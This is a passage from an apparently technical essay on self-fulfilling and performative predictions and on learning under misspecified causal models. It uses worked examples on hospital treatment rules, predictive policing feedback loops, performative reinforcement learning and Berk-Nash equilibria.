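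The hospital trains a model to predict survival from a patient's group, and the model learns the two recorded rates. Because the treatment is scarce, the hospital reserves it for patients with a predicted survival above 0.6. Group 1 loses the treatment and its survival rate drops to 0.3. Everyone in group 2 gets it, and their rate rises to 0.9. The hospital still treats 500 out of 1,000 patients, but 600 survive instead of 650. There would have been 700 survivors if the hospital had given all 500 treatments to group 1, because treatment raises survival by 40 percentage points in group 1 and by 20 in group 2.

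A standard test of the model would show an improvement. The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With two groups, it is

AUC = ½ [ P(group 2 | survived) + P(group 1 | died) ]

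Under the old policy, 62% of survivors came from group 2 and 71% of deaths from group 1, so the AUC was 0.66. Under the new policy, those shares rose to 75% and 87.5%, and the AUC rose to 0.81.

The hospital's mistake was to read a forecast made under the old treatment policy as a fact about the patients. If the doctors treat a share π(x) of group x, what the model learns is

f(x) = π(x) P(survival | x, treated) + (1 − π(x)) P(survival | x, untreated)

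The 0.5 for group 1 was right as long as π was one half. The hospital used it to set π to zero.

If an engineer now retrains the model, it will predict 0.3 and 0.9, the rule will treat the same patients as before, and the forecasts will match the results. The belief that group 1 patients have poor prospects has become self-confirming. Each new group 1 patient adds a record that supports it, so a pessimistic penalty would shrink.

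An agent that predicted survival separately for treated and untreated patients would be in a more familiar position. It would no longer treat group 1, but its estimate of that group's survival with treatment would still be 0.7, from the old records. The hospital's model leaves out treatment, so it can't distinguish survival with treatment from survival without it.

### Harmful predictions that pass their tests

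van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this can happen. They call a model and its treatment threshold self-fulfilling if the AUC stays the same or rises once the threshold decides who gets treated. They call the model harmful if some group then has worse outcomes than under the old policy. "Self-fulfilling" here refers to how well the model ranks patients, so the forecasts themselves may be off, as the 0.5 for group 1 was.

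The theorem covers one treatment, one outcome and one feature that divides patients into two groups. It assumes that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, that the new policy treats only the group with the higher forecast, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The model is always self-fulfilling if the treatment doesn't make the predicted outcome less likely in either group, and never self-fulfilling if the treatment makes it less likely in both. When the outcome is a good one, such as survival, the model is harmful exactly when the new policy withdraws the treatment from a group that benefited from it or gives the treatment to a group that is hurt by it.

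Van Amsterdam and colleagues' proof relies on the fact that, under these assumptions, only one group's treatment changes. If the treatment helps, either the group with the better forecast starts receiving it and does even better, or the group with the worse forecast stops receiving it and does even worse. In both cases the gap between the groups' outcomes widens, so the AUC rises.

The theorem doesn't cover the hospital's old policy of treating half the patients, but it would cover a policy of treating everyone. Under that policy, the recorded survival rates would be 0.7 and 0.9, and the AUC would be 0.66. A threshold of 0.8 would then end treatment for group 1, which would raise the AUC to 0.81 but reduce survivors from 800 to 600 per 1,000 patients.

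Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A medical centre wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it reserves the therapy for those with the longest expected survival. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The centre therefore withdraws the therapy from the patients who benefit from it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also varied the size of the treatment effect and other quantities in a numerical experiment. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even when treatment effects were not extreme, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. They also appeared when the treatment helped one group and hurt the other, although the theorem's guarantees do not apply in that situation.

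A rising AUC can also be good news. Under the theorem's assumptions, its meaning depends on the old policy and on whether the predicted outcome is one that patients want:

| Predicted outcome | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Survival | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
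| Heart attack | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer this only for looking back at a model that a hospital has already started using without a proper evaluation. The table leaves out how well the model ranked patients in the old data, because that has no bearing on whether using the model does harm.

Another common test is calibration. A model is calibrated if half of the patients it gives a forecast of 0.5 have the outcome, and likewise for every other forecast. The second theorem concerns a model that is calibrated on the old data and a new policy that treats only some patients. The model stays calibrated after deployment if and only if, in every group, either the policy has not changed or the treatment has no effect.

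The reason is that the change in a group's survival rate equals

(new share treated − old share treated) × effect of the treatment

For group 1 this product is (0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = −0.2, and for group 2 it is (1 − 0.5) × 0.2 = +0.1. The product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. A model that stays calibrated has therefore changed nothing that matters to patients, and van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model useless for treatment decisions.

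The hospital's model would have failed a calibration check, since it predicted a survival rate of 0.5 for group 1 and the actual rate was only 0.3. But a model that saved lives would fail the same check. The hospital's model would also pass after retraining, because its new forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 are calibrated as long as the hospital keeps its policy. Updating a model is nevertheless widely recommended when its performance declines, and van Amsterdam and colleagues find that the monitoring plans of American and European drug regulators concentrate on predictive performance.

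### Mistakes that leave no trace

Doctors faced this problem before they had prediction models. When a patient is in a coma after a cardiac arrest, doctors who expect a poor outcome may withdraw life support, and the patient then dies as they expected. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* reports on 2,391 such patients, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. A panel of 38 experts reviewed these deaths and judged that 913 of the patients, or 64%, had some chance of recovery.

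These are opinions about what might have happened, and "some chance" may be a small one. Nobody can check them, so if the prognosis was wrong, the doctors can't learn from the error, a problem that *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, as when the patient would have died anyway, but the entry in the chart is the same for both.

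A reasonable rule can also become a bad one without anyone noticing. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model might put some stem-cell transplant patients in this group. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital's records will not show it, because these patients never receive it.

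*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that models that learn from the results of their own decisions should give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This leaves less data to learn from, so the paper also suggests looking at patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. At the hospital, such patients in group 1 would reveal the missing 0.7, provided doctors picked them at random.

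### Stable models and best models

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that this need not happen. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast ŷ, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal of the unit square at some point, where R(ŷ) = ŷ and the forecast comes true even though people respond to it.

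More than one forecast may come true. At the hospital, a forecast survival rate of 0.6 or less for group 1 leads to no treatment and an actual rate of 0.3, while a higher forecast leads to treatment and an actual rate of 0.7. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7 would therefore both come true. The 1954 result does not apply here because R jumps at 0.6, but R's graph still meets the diagonal at these two points.

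The share of group 1 that the hospital's former doctors treated determines which of them the hospital reaches. If that share was q, the first model predicts a survival rate of 0.3 + 0.4q for group 1, which exceeds 0.6 when q is above 0.75. Had the doctors treated 80% of group 1 instead of 50%, the hospital would have treated all of group 1 under the same rule, and 70% would have survived.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also titled *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. In causal terms, it is the interventional distribution under do(θ). A model θ_S is performatively stable if no other model fits the data it produces any better:

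θ_S minimises E[ loss(θ) ] over θ, with data from D(θ_S)

A model θ_O is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error after deployment, with each candidate judged on the data that it would itself produce:

θ_O minimises E[ loss(θ) ] over θ, with data from D(θ)

An engineer can test for stability by collecting current data, retraining and checking whether the model improves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because nothing in its data contradicts it. Optimality is much harder to test, because current data generally don't show how a different model would perform once deployed.

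A biased coin shows the difference. Suppose it comes up heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, where the model's forecast of heads is 0.5 + θ, so a higher forecast makes heads more likely. (In Perdomo and colleagues' version, the coin has an equally common second state in which heads and tails swap roles.) A model trained on flips from before any forecast was published predicts 0.70. Deploying it raises the true chance of heads to 0.74. Repeated retraining then moves the forecast to 0.74, then 0.748, and on toward 0.75, where it matches the true chance.

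The optimal model predicts heads with probability 0.83, but heads then comes up only 77% of the time. The forecast still pushes the coin further from even odds, which makes it easier to predict. The model's average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish this steering, which reduces error by making the world more predictable, from learning, which reduces error by fitting the world better.

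Retraining does not always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

ε measures how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data or the model. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the coin, the distance shrinks to a fifth each round, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining never converges in some examples.

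Retraining can converge to a bad model. Stable and optimal models must be close if the data respond weakly to the model and the loss is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the stable model has the highest error of all possible models once ε exceeds half of γ/β, which is well inside the range where retraining converges.

The hospital doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because a tiny change in a forecast near 0.6 switches the treatment of a whole group. The example also shows a limit of the framework, in which the "best" model is defined by prediction error and not by survival. If the hospital treats only group 2, survival rates are 0.3 in group 1 and 0.9 in group 2. If it treats everyone, they are 0.7 and 0.9. The lowest possible average squared error is 0.15 in both cases, because an outcome with a 30% chance is as hard to predict as one with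 a 70% chance. Both models are stable and performatively optimal, though 200 more people in every 1,000 die when the hospital treats only group 2.

### When the environment responds to the policy

In the hospital, the treatment worked equally well whatever the model predicted, so a world model that took the treatment as an input could have stayed correct throughout. Taking the action as an input helps less when the environment responds to the agent's general behaviour. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) gives the example of people who use a recommender system or a chatbot and adapt as its policy changes. The agent's behaviour may then change P(y | do(a)) itself, so that the same recommendation has a different effect a year later.

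*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea of stability to settings where both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states depend on the deployed policy. Repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the rewards and probabilities change smoothly with how often the agent visits each state and takes each action, and if retraining includes a regularisation term, which discourages abrupt changes. The 2024 paper adds an environment that depends on its own past as well as the current policy. Its method can deploy the same policy several times before retraining, which gives users time to adapt.

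These guarantees concern stability. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that all earlier work in the field sought stable policies, which are generally not optimal, and aims to find the optimal policy instead. "Optimal" is a more useful standard here than in prediction because it is defined by the agent's reward. An agent rewarded for patients' survival would prefer the policy that saved the extra 200 patients.

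*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects performative stability with a case that Ortega and colleagues warned about, training language models on text that earlier models wrote. It also cites findings that repeated training on generated text can make a model lose some of the variety in its original data, a failure known as model collapse.

### Police patrols and crime records

Predictive policing systems use past crime records to decide where to send patrols, and the crimes those patrols discover become new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls that stand for recorded crimes in two areas. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and send their one officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of that colour.

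Suppose crime is equally common in both areas, but the urn starts with 609 balls for the first and 379 for the second. The first area's share of the balls then settles at a random value, which follows a beta distribution with parameters 609 and 379 and has a 95% chance of being within about three percentage points of 62%. The police will keep sending about 62% of patrols to the first area, and about 62% of newly discovered crimes will come from there, so the records will keep supporting a difference in crime that doesn't exist.

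If crime is even slightly more common in one area, the model eventually sends every patrol there. Ensign and colleagues give the example of crime rates of 10% and 11%. The model finds the right area but enormously exaggerates the difference. Convergence can also take a very long time. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for the two areas and keeps every ball, the records of the 11% area must grow roughly 30 billionfold before they outnumber the other area's nine to one.

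Real systems give more weight to recent crimes, which speeds up the process. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving each ball a 1% chance of being removed each round. The 609 and 379 were the actual numbers of past records for two areas of Oakland, California, and estimates of drug use put the true rates at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents per day. If patrols were allocated in proportion to crime, they would go to the first area 56.7% of the time. Over 1,000 simulated days, the probability of sending them there moved towards 100%.

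Crimes that residents report don't depend on patrols, so they weaken the feedback loop. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the paper's formula puts the first area's share of patrols at 59.9%, only about three percentage points too high. That result assumes residents report crime equally well everywhere.

The loop arises because the system counts crimes without allowing for how often the police looked. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding discovered crimes in proportion to the patrols an area receives. If 90% of patrols go to one of two areas, the system ignores 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other. With this change, the urns appeared to converge to the true proportions. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial system, the predictions then varied around the right proportion, though with a lot of noise. The remedy still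 needs some patrols in every area, because weighting can't replace missing records.

A 2026 simulation of Baltimore, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, also found that police were spread less evenly across neighbourhoods after about a year than on the first day. But neither simulation establishes what happens in a real city. In Ensign and colleagues' model, patrols affect only the records of crime, not crime itself, so the false belief about crime never comes true, unlike the hospital's low forecast for group 1, which led to real deaths. If patrols deter crime, as Perdomo and colleagues say they may, a forecast of high crime could help prevent it.

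### Predictions that defeat themselves

A traffic service that predicts an empty road may send enough drivers there to fill it. Such a prediction makes itself false, so the error shows up in the data.

The hospital would see this if it reversed its rule and treated the patients with a predicted survival below 0.6. Group 1 would get the treatment and group 2 would not, and 70% of each would survive. Of the policies that treat 500 patients in 1,000, this one saves the most lives. But the model's AUC would fall to 0.5, no better than guessing, because the treatment would have removed the difference that the model predicted.

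*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated how interventions affect the AUC of a published model that uses electronic health records. Some patients whom the model had flagged, but whom doctors had not treated, received a simulated intervention that prevented a share of the bad outcomes. As interventions became more frequent and more effective, the AUC dropped sharply. Someone who judged the model by its AUC might therefore withdraw it, although its real ability to recognise patients at risk had not changed.

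Retraining would not solve the hospital's problem either. After the first round, a new model predicts 0.7 for both groups, so the hospital treats nobody and group 1's survival rate falls to 0.3. The next model predicts 0.3 for group 1, so the hospital treats that group again and its rate returns to 0.7. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a forecast of at least one half makes the outcome 0 and a lower forecast makes it 1. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever.

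Something similar could happen with a tool that predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, which describes the tool's fourth version, points out that family doctors already see the third version's scores and may act on them. If a doctor keeps a high-risk patient out of hospital, the new training data will show no admission. A model trained on that data could rate similar patients as low-risk, and doctors might then stop giving them extra care.

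Unlike the self-fulfilling rule, the alternation lets the hospital see group 1 both with and without the treatment over two rounds. If the hospital records who was treated and keeps both sets of results, it can work out that treatment adds 40 percentage points. This assumes that nothing else changed between the rounds. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that this assumption often fails in before-and-after comparisons, so they prefer a randomised trial.

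## Can a wrong causal model fit everything the agent sees?

The hospital could learn its treatment's effect once it recorded who was treated and compared the two rounds. An agent with such records can still misread them if none of the models it considers has the right causal structure. Statisticians call a model class misspecified when it leaves out the true model.

In the 80/20 clinic, the greedy agent found its mistake. Suppose the engineer now treats the 12-point gap between B and A in the charts as a fixed fact about the drugs. New results change only one number in the model, a base rate for how ill the current patients are. The agent gives B to everyone, and 55% recover instead of the predicted 70%. Its model can explain this only by patients having become sicker, so the agent lowers both estimates by 15 points, to 0.55 for B and 0.43 for A. It keeps prescribing B, and its forecasts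 are correct from then on.

Experiments wouldn't correct this agent's model. If it gave each treatment to half of its patients, 70% would recover on A and 55% on B. But its model fixes B's recovery rate at 12 points above A's, so the least-squares fit to these results would be 56.5% for A and 68.5% for B. The agent would still prefer B, even after seeing A do better in thousands of patients.

### Cobras and sunrises

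Halpern, Piermont and Vierø study how an agent revises its causal beliefs in *Unintended Consequences* (2026). They describe the world by a list of variables and give each variable that depends on others an equation. One of their examples is a story about colonial India, in which a governor tries to reduce the number of cobras by paying a bounty for dead ones. Locals start breeding cobras for the money, and many of the snakes escape. With the number of snakes on a scale from 0 to 2, and every other variable either 0 or 1, the true equations are

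hunting = bounty

breeding = bounty

snakes = 1 − hunting + 2 × breeding

The governor's model leaves out breeding, so its last equation is snakes = 1 − hunting.

Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value and leaving the other equations alone. An action is an intervention together with a list of variables the agent observes afterwards. The governor can set the bounty to 0 or 1 and then count the snakes. His utility is −2 for each unit of snakes, minus 1 more if he pays hunters. He expects a utility of −2 without a bounty and −1 with one, so he introduces it. The snakes increase to 2 units, and his utility is −5.

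Bayes' rule can't handle this result. The governor was certain of his model, the model gave the result a probability of zero, and the rule would have him divide zero by zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore equip their agent with a conditional probability system, which assigns a distribution μ_F to every set F of models. If only the models in F could have produced an observation o, the agent switches to μ_F and gives each model M in F a new probability proportional to

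μ_F(M) × π(M, o)

where π(M, o) is the probability of o under M. In the example, the governor's backup distribution puts all its weight on the true model, so he withdraws the bounty.

This good outcome depends on the backup distribution, which is assumed in the example. If the governor's next hypothesis had been that the bounty was too small, the governor would have raised it.

In their other story, a tribe performs a ritual before every dawn because it believes the sun would not rise without it. The sun rises every day, as the tribe's model predicts. The tribe values a day with the ritual and a sunrise at 9, and a day with neither at 0. Skipping the ritual once would refute the model. But the tribe is certain of the model, so its members expect to learn nothing from skipping and have no reason to try it, however much they care about the future.

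The tribe is in a steady state. A belief and an action form a steady state when the action is the best one given the belief, counting both its immediate payoff and the value of what the agent expects to learn from it, and whatever the agent then observes leaves the belief unchanged. The governor was not in a steady state when he introduced the bounty, because the action he preferred exposed his error. If his model had made the bounty look like a waste of money, he would never have offered it. He would then have observed one snake with no bounty, which fits both models.

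If chance plays no part and an agent's conditional probability system covers the true model, the agent's beliefs and actions always reach a steady state. There are finitely many models, and every observation that changes the agent's beliefs rules out at least one of them, so the changes must stop. The tribe's backup distribution contains the true model, so the tribe's beliefs must also settle, and they settle on a false belief on the first morning.

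With chance, the agent may never settle. In an example of Halpern and colleagues, an agent chooses between right and left and considers two models. In one, right wins 75% of the time and left 50%. In the other, the figures are reversed. In reality both win 50% of the time. Suppose the agent favours right. Each win multiplies its odds that right is the better side by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Wins and losses are equally common, so an average pair of rounds multiplies the odds by 0.75. Sooner or later the agent switches to left, where the same thing happens, and it keeps switching forever. No result ever refutes either model, because both allow wins and losses on both sides. (The switching costs this agent nothing, since the two sides are equally good.)

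### The best-fitting wrong model

What an agent ends up believing when all its models are wrong depends on which of them comes closest to the data. The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that someone who merely watches a process, and updates by Bayes' rule, will concentrate on the models with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended this to agents whose actions influence the data. For an action a and a model θ, the divergence is

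D(a, θ) = Σ_y P(y | do(a)) × ln[ P(y | do(a)) / P_θ(y | a) ]

where P_θ(y | a) is the probability that model θ gives to outcome y after action a. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it has the highest expected payoff under some belief that gives weight only to the models that minimise D(a, θ). If the agent varies its actions, the definition uses the average divergence, weighted by how often it takes each action.

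The equilibrium is circular because the action determines which model fits best, and the best-fitting model determines which action looks best. One problem can have several such equilibria.

An example with two actions comes from Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*. A seller produces a low output of 1 or a high output of 2. A competitor sees this choice and then produces y, which is also 1 or 2. The seller's payoff is

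a × (4.5 − a − y)

The competitor's output y is 2 with probability 2/3 if the seller produces little and 1/3 if the seller produces a lot. But the seller believes that the competitor decides without seeing the seller's output, so every model the seller considers has a single probability p that y is 2. The best-fitting p is the share of the competitor's observed outputs that were 2.

| Seller's usual output | Best-fitting p | Expected payoff of low output | Expected payoff of high output |
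|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2/3 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| High | 1/3 | 2.17 | 2.33 |

Both rows are equilibria. A seller who produces little sees a competitor who usually produces a lot, concludes that the market has no room for more, and continues to produce little. The payoff is 1.83, exactly as the seller expected, and the divergence is zero. The seller would earn 2.33 by producing a lot, because the competitor would cut back, but the seller has no model in which that could happen.

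If a player's models include the truth, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a self-confirming equilibrium as described earlier, in which the player can keep false beliefs only about actions it doesn't take. Esponda and Pouzo point out that when the models are misspecified, the player's beliefs can stay wrong even if it experiments all the time.

### Choices that follow what the model leaves out

Esponda and Pouzo's example of an instructor shows how this happens. A student performs twice, and the two performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After the first performance, s, the instructor praises or criticises the student. This has no effect on the second performance, s′. But the instructor doesn't know that an unusually good performance tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, and believes that

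s′ = s + θ_praise + noise, or s′ = s + θ_criticism + noise

depending on which feedback the student received.

Students whom an instructor praises for above-average performances will do worse the next time, by 0.80 on average, and those the instructor criticizes will improve by the same amount. The instructor's model fits these results best if praise harms performance and criticism improves it.

This belief then changes how the instructor gives feedback. Esponda and Pouzo assume that the instructor wants good second performances but loses κ|s| in payoff for dishonest feedback, such as criticising good work. With κ = 2, the instructor in equilibrium criticises any performance below about 0.88. That is 81% of performances, including many good ones. The instructor believes that criticism adds 0.33 to the next performance and that praise takes away 1.43.

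This instructor uses both actions every day and has ample data on each. But the choice between them depends on s, and the model is wrong about the effect of s. The error about s therefore appears as an effect of the feedback, much as the severity of the illness appeared as an effect of the doctors' treatments. Here, though, s is recorded, and the agent's own choices create the misleading correlation.

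The survey *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) mentions a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits its campaign for the holiday sales. Suppose the firm would sell 150 units in December and 100 in every other month, whether or not it advertised. As long as its model leaves out the season, advertising seems to add 50 units, and each new year of data fits that estimate.

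Choosing between praise and criticism by coin toss would correct the instructor's estimates of their effects. If the feedback didn't depend on s, the average change after both praise and criticism would be zero, so the best-fitting effects would be zero too. The instructor's model would still be wrong about s, but the instructor would go back to honest feedback. Randomising wouldn't help the clinic's agent with the fixed 12-point gap in this way, because none of its models has the right difference between the treatments. Randomising helps if at least one model in the class is right about the effects of the actions, even if it is wrong about everything else.

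### Which errors last

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the players' behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The converse doesn't hold in general, because players who optimise exactly may never reach some equilibria. Fudenberg and colleagues work out which equilibria a single agent with finitely many actions and any degree of patience can reach.

"Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning" proves that an agent's actions can settle only on a uniform Berk-Nash equilibrium. If several models fit the agent's data equally well but predict different results for the action it is taking, that action must be the best one under each of them. An action that is best under only some of these models won't last, because random variation in the data will eventually favor a model under which another action is better.

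Consider a seller who can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. Customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the seller thinks they are spread evenly either between 0 and 8 or between 2 and 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy. The low range predicts 3/8 and the high range predicts 5/8, so they are equally wrong. If the seller cares only about today's revenue, they charge 5 when the high range seems more likely and 4 when the low range does.

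At a price of 5, each sale multiplies the odds on the high range by 5/3, and each refusal multiplies them by 3/5. Sales and refusals are equally common, so the odds drift with no trend and eventually drop below even. The seller then cuts the price to 4, where 75% of customers buy, exactly as the high range predicts. The odds climb again and the price returns to 5. The price keeps switching forever, although 5 is the only Berk-Nash equilibrium. The seller earns 2.5 per customer at a price of 5 and 3 at a price of 4, so in this case switching earns more than staying at 5.

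An equilibrium is uniformly strict if its action is the only best one under every belief over the best-fitting models. The second theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues states that an equilibrium is uniformly strict if and only if an agent that starts with enough confidence in models close to the best-fitting ones will probably take the equilibrium action forever. When the agent thinks its actions have no influence on outcomes, like the seller with the observant competitor, each uniformly strict equilibrium has some chance of being the final one, whatever initial probabilities the agent gives to the models in its class. The seller may therefore end up with either high or low output, and no starting belief within the class rules out the worse one.

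When the models of the forward-looking agents discussed earlier include the truth, their chance of getting stuck on a wrong action shrinks to zero as they give more weight to the future. This patience may not help at all when their models exclude the truth. Suppose an agent knows that a safe action succeeds 40% of the time, and thinks that a new action succeeds either 30% or 70% of the time. The true figure is 50%, so the new action is better. The two false figures are equally far from the truth, so as the agent tries the new action, its odds between them wander as the price-setter's did. At some point the odds on 70% fall so low that even a very patient agent gives up on the new action. The safe action provides no evidence about the new one, so the agent never tries the new one again. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this happens with certainty whatever the discount factor, though a more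 patient agent takes longer to give up.

An agent can also get stuck by wrongly blaming failure on low skill. In another of their examples, a worker chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2, and succeeds with probability 1/12, 1/2 or 9/10. The worker underestimates how much effort matters, and thinks the probabilities are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, all shifted up or down by the same amount, at most 1/4, depending on the worker's skill. A worker who makes no effort succeeds 1/12 of the time, which the lowest possible skill explains perfectly, since 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Under that model, making an effort isn't worthwhile, but an effort of 2 would actually bring an average payoff of 0.8 instead of 0.

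### Corrections that lead away from the truth

An agent can also start with correct beliefs about something and lose them by acting. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) shows this for overconfident agents.

In the simplest version, average output is

a + φ − L(e − φ)

where a is the agent's ability, φ is some outside condition, such as how good the agent's teammates are, and e is the agent's action, such as how much work to leave to them. Output is highest when e matches φ, and L is the loss from a mismatch. The agent never doubts its estimate of its own ability, and this estimate is too high.

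Suppose a and φ are both 0, but the agent is sure that its ability is 1. Let the loss be half the size of the mismatch. The agent starts with the correct belief that φ is 0, so it chooses e = 0, which is the best action. It expects an output of 1 and gets 0. Since its ability isn't in question, its teammates must be worse than it thought. The value of φ that explains an output of 0 solves

1 + φ − ½|0 − φ| = 0

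which gives φ = −2/3. The agent now trusts its teammates less and lowers e to −2/3. This is a mistake, and it costs 1/3, so output drops to −1/3. The agent thought that its action now matched φ and expected an output of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, so it concludes that its teammates are worse still. If it keeps each action long enough for the latest results to dominate, its beliefs develop like this:

| Action e | Average output | New belief about φ |
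|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| −0.67 | −0.33 | −1.11 |
| −1.11 | −0.56 | −1.41 |
| ... | ... | ... |
| −2 | −1 | −2 |

Each step is two thirds as large as the one before, so the belief ends at −2. At that belief, the agent expects an output of 1 − 2 = −1 and gets −1. If it had been unable to change its action, its belief would have stopped at −2/3 and its output would have stayed at its maximum of 0. Heidhues and colleagues prove that when the best action rises with φ and doesn't rise with ability, an agent that starts at or above the best action ends up further from the truth if it can respond to what it learns than if it can't.

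They also prove that the error is larger when a given mismatch causes more loss. If the loss is a share k of the mismatch, the final belief in this example is −1/(1 − k), so raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the belief from −2 to −10 and output from −1 to −9. This happens because the agent blames its teammates for the loss its own action causes, and a larger k increases that loss.

A routine check wouldn't reveal the error, because once its beliefs have settled, the agent predicts average output correctly and the remaining deviations look exactly like the noise it expects.

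Underconfidence is less harmful than overconfidence. An agent that thinks its ability is −1 gets more than it expects and at first concludes that φ is 2. It raises e to 2 and loses 1. This disappointing result lowers its belief to 2/3, where it stays, with a loss of only 1/3. Heidhues and colleagues show that in this simple version the loss never exceeds the amount by which the agent underrates itself, whereas the loss from overconfidence can be any multiple of the error.

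Overconfidence does no lasting harm if ability and φ affect output only through a combined quantity. For example, if output depends only on the team's total ability, an agent that overrates itself by 1 underrates its teammates by 1 and gets the total right. The two errors cancel for every action, so the agent chooses well.

The evidence that real people behave this way is mostly anecdotal. Heidhues and colleagues cite descriptions of managers who respond to a disappointing subordinate with tighter control, which lowers the subordinate's motivation and worsens the results. These accounts fit the theory, but they also fit simpler explanations, such as a subordinate who really is getting worse.

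### A correlation mistaken for a lever

In the 1970s, American economists debated whether a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. The two had often moved in opposite directions, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. Keynesians thought policy could exploit this pattern. Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent argued that only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, so a policy of steady inflation stops working once people expect it.

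Suppose Lucas and Sargent are right, and that the central bank plans an inflation rate of a per cent. Then, leaving out some noise,

inflation = a + shock

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − a)

Average unemployment is 5% whatever inflation rate the bank plans. But whenever inflation happens to be a point higher than planned, unemployment is half a point lower, so a regression of unemployment on inflation has a slope of −0.5 under every policy.

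Suppose a central bank thinks this slope is the effect of inflation on unemployment. It believes that unemployment = c − 0.5 × inflation, and estimates c from recent data. It wants to minimize the sum of the squares of average unemployment and average inflation. If it starts with zero inflation, it estimates that c is 5 and calculates that 2% inflation would bring unemployment down to 4%. It plans 2%, but unemployment stays at 5%. It now estimates that c is 6, concludes that the economy has got worse, and plans 2.4%. After a few more rounds it arrives at 2.5% inflation with c = 6.25, and the 5% unemployment it then expects matches what it observes.

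The policy is now self-confirming. The bank believes that ending inflation would raise unemployment to 6.25%. Its data on the slope are excellent, but they don't test this belief, because they only show what happens when inflation departs from the plan, not when the plan itself changes.

The bank can doubt its model and still never correct it. Suppose it gives equal weight to two models. In one, unemployment is 5% whatever inflation the bank plans. In the other, unemployment is 5.625 − 0.5a, where a is planned inflation. Its best plan is then 1.25% inflation, and at that rate both models predict 5% unemployment, so the bank never learns which is right. There is a self-confirming policy of this kind for every weight the bank might give to the idea that planning more inflation lowers unemployment, and the more weight it gives that idea, the more inflation it plans.

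The opposite mistake can be just as stable. If inflation really did lower unemployment, with unemployment equal to 5 − 0.5 × inflation, a central bank that didn't believe this would plan zero inflation and see 5% unemployment, as it expected. It would never find out that it could have had 4% unemployment by accepting 2% inflation.

### How a steady state ends

The governor gave up his model because he saw something it ruled out. Few models in practice rule anything out so firmly. The clinic's agent with the fixed gap would never see a result its models ruled out, since any number of recoveries has some probability under any base rate between 0 and 1. Esponda and Pouzo assume that no feasible event is impossible under all of an agent's models, because an equilibrium might not exist otherwise. Their agents can therefore be surprised repeatedly without abandoning their whole set of models. To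 do that, an agent needs a rule for rejecting all its models together when even the best one fits badly. Such a rule would have helped the clinic's agent after a trial of both treatments, when its best model was off by more than 13 points on each. It wouldn't help the seller with low output, because the seller's false model fits perfectly.

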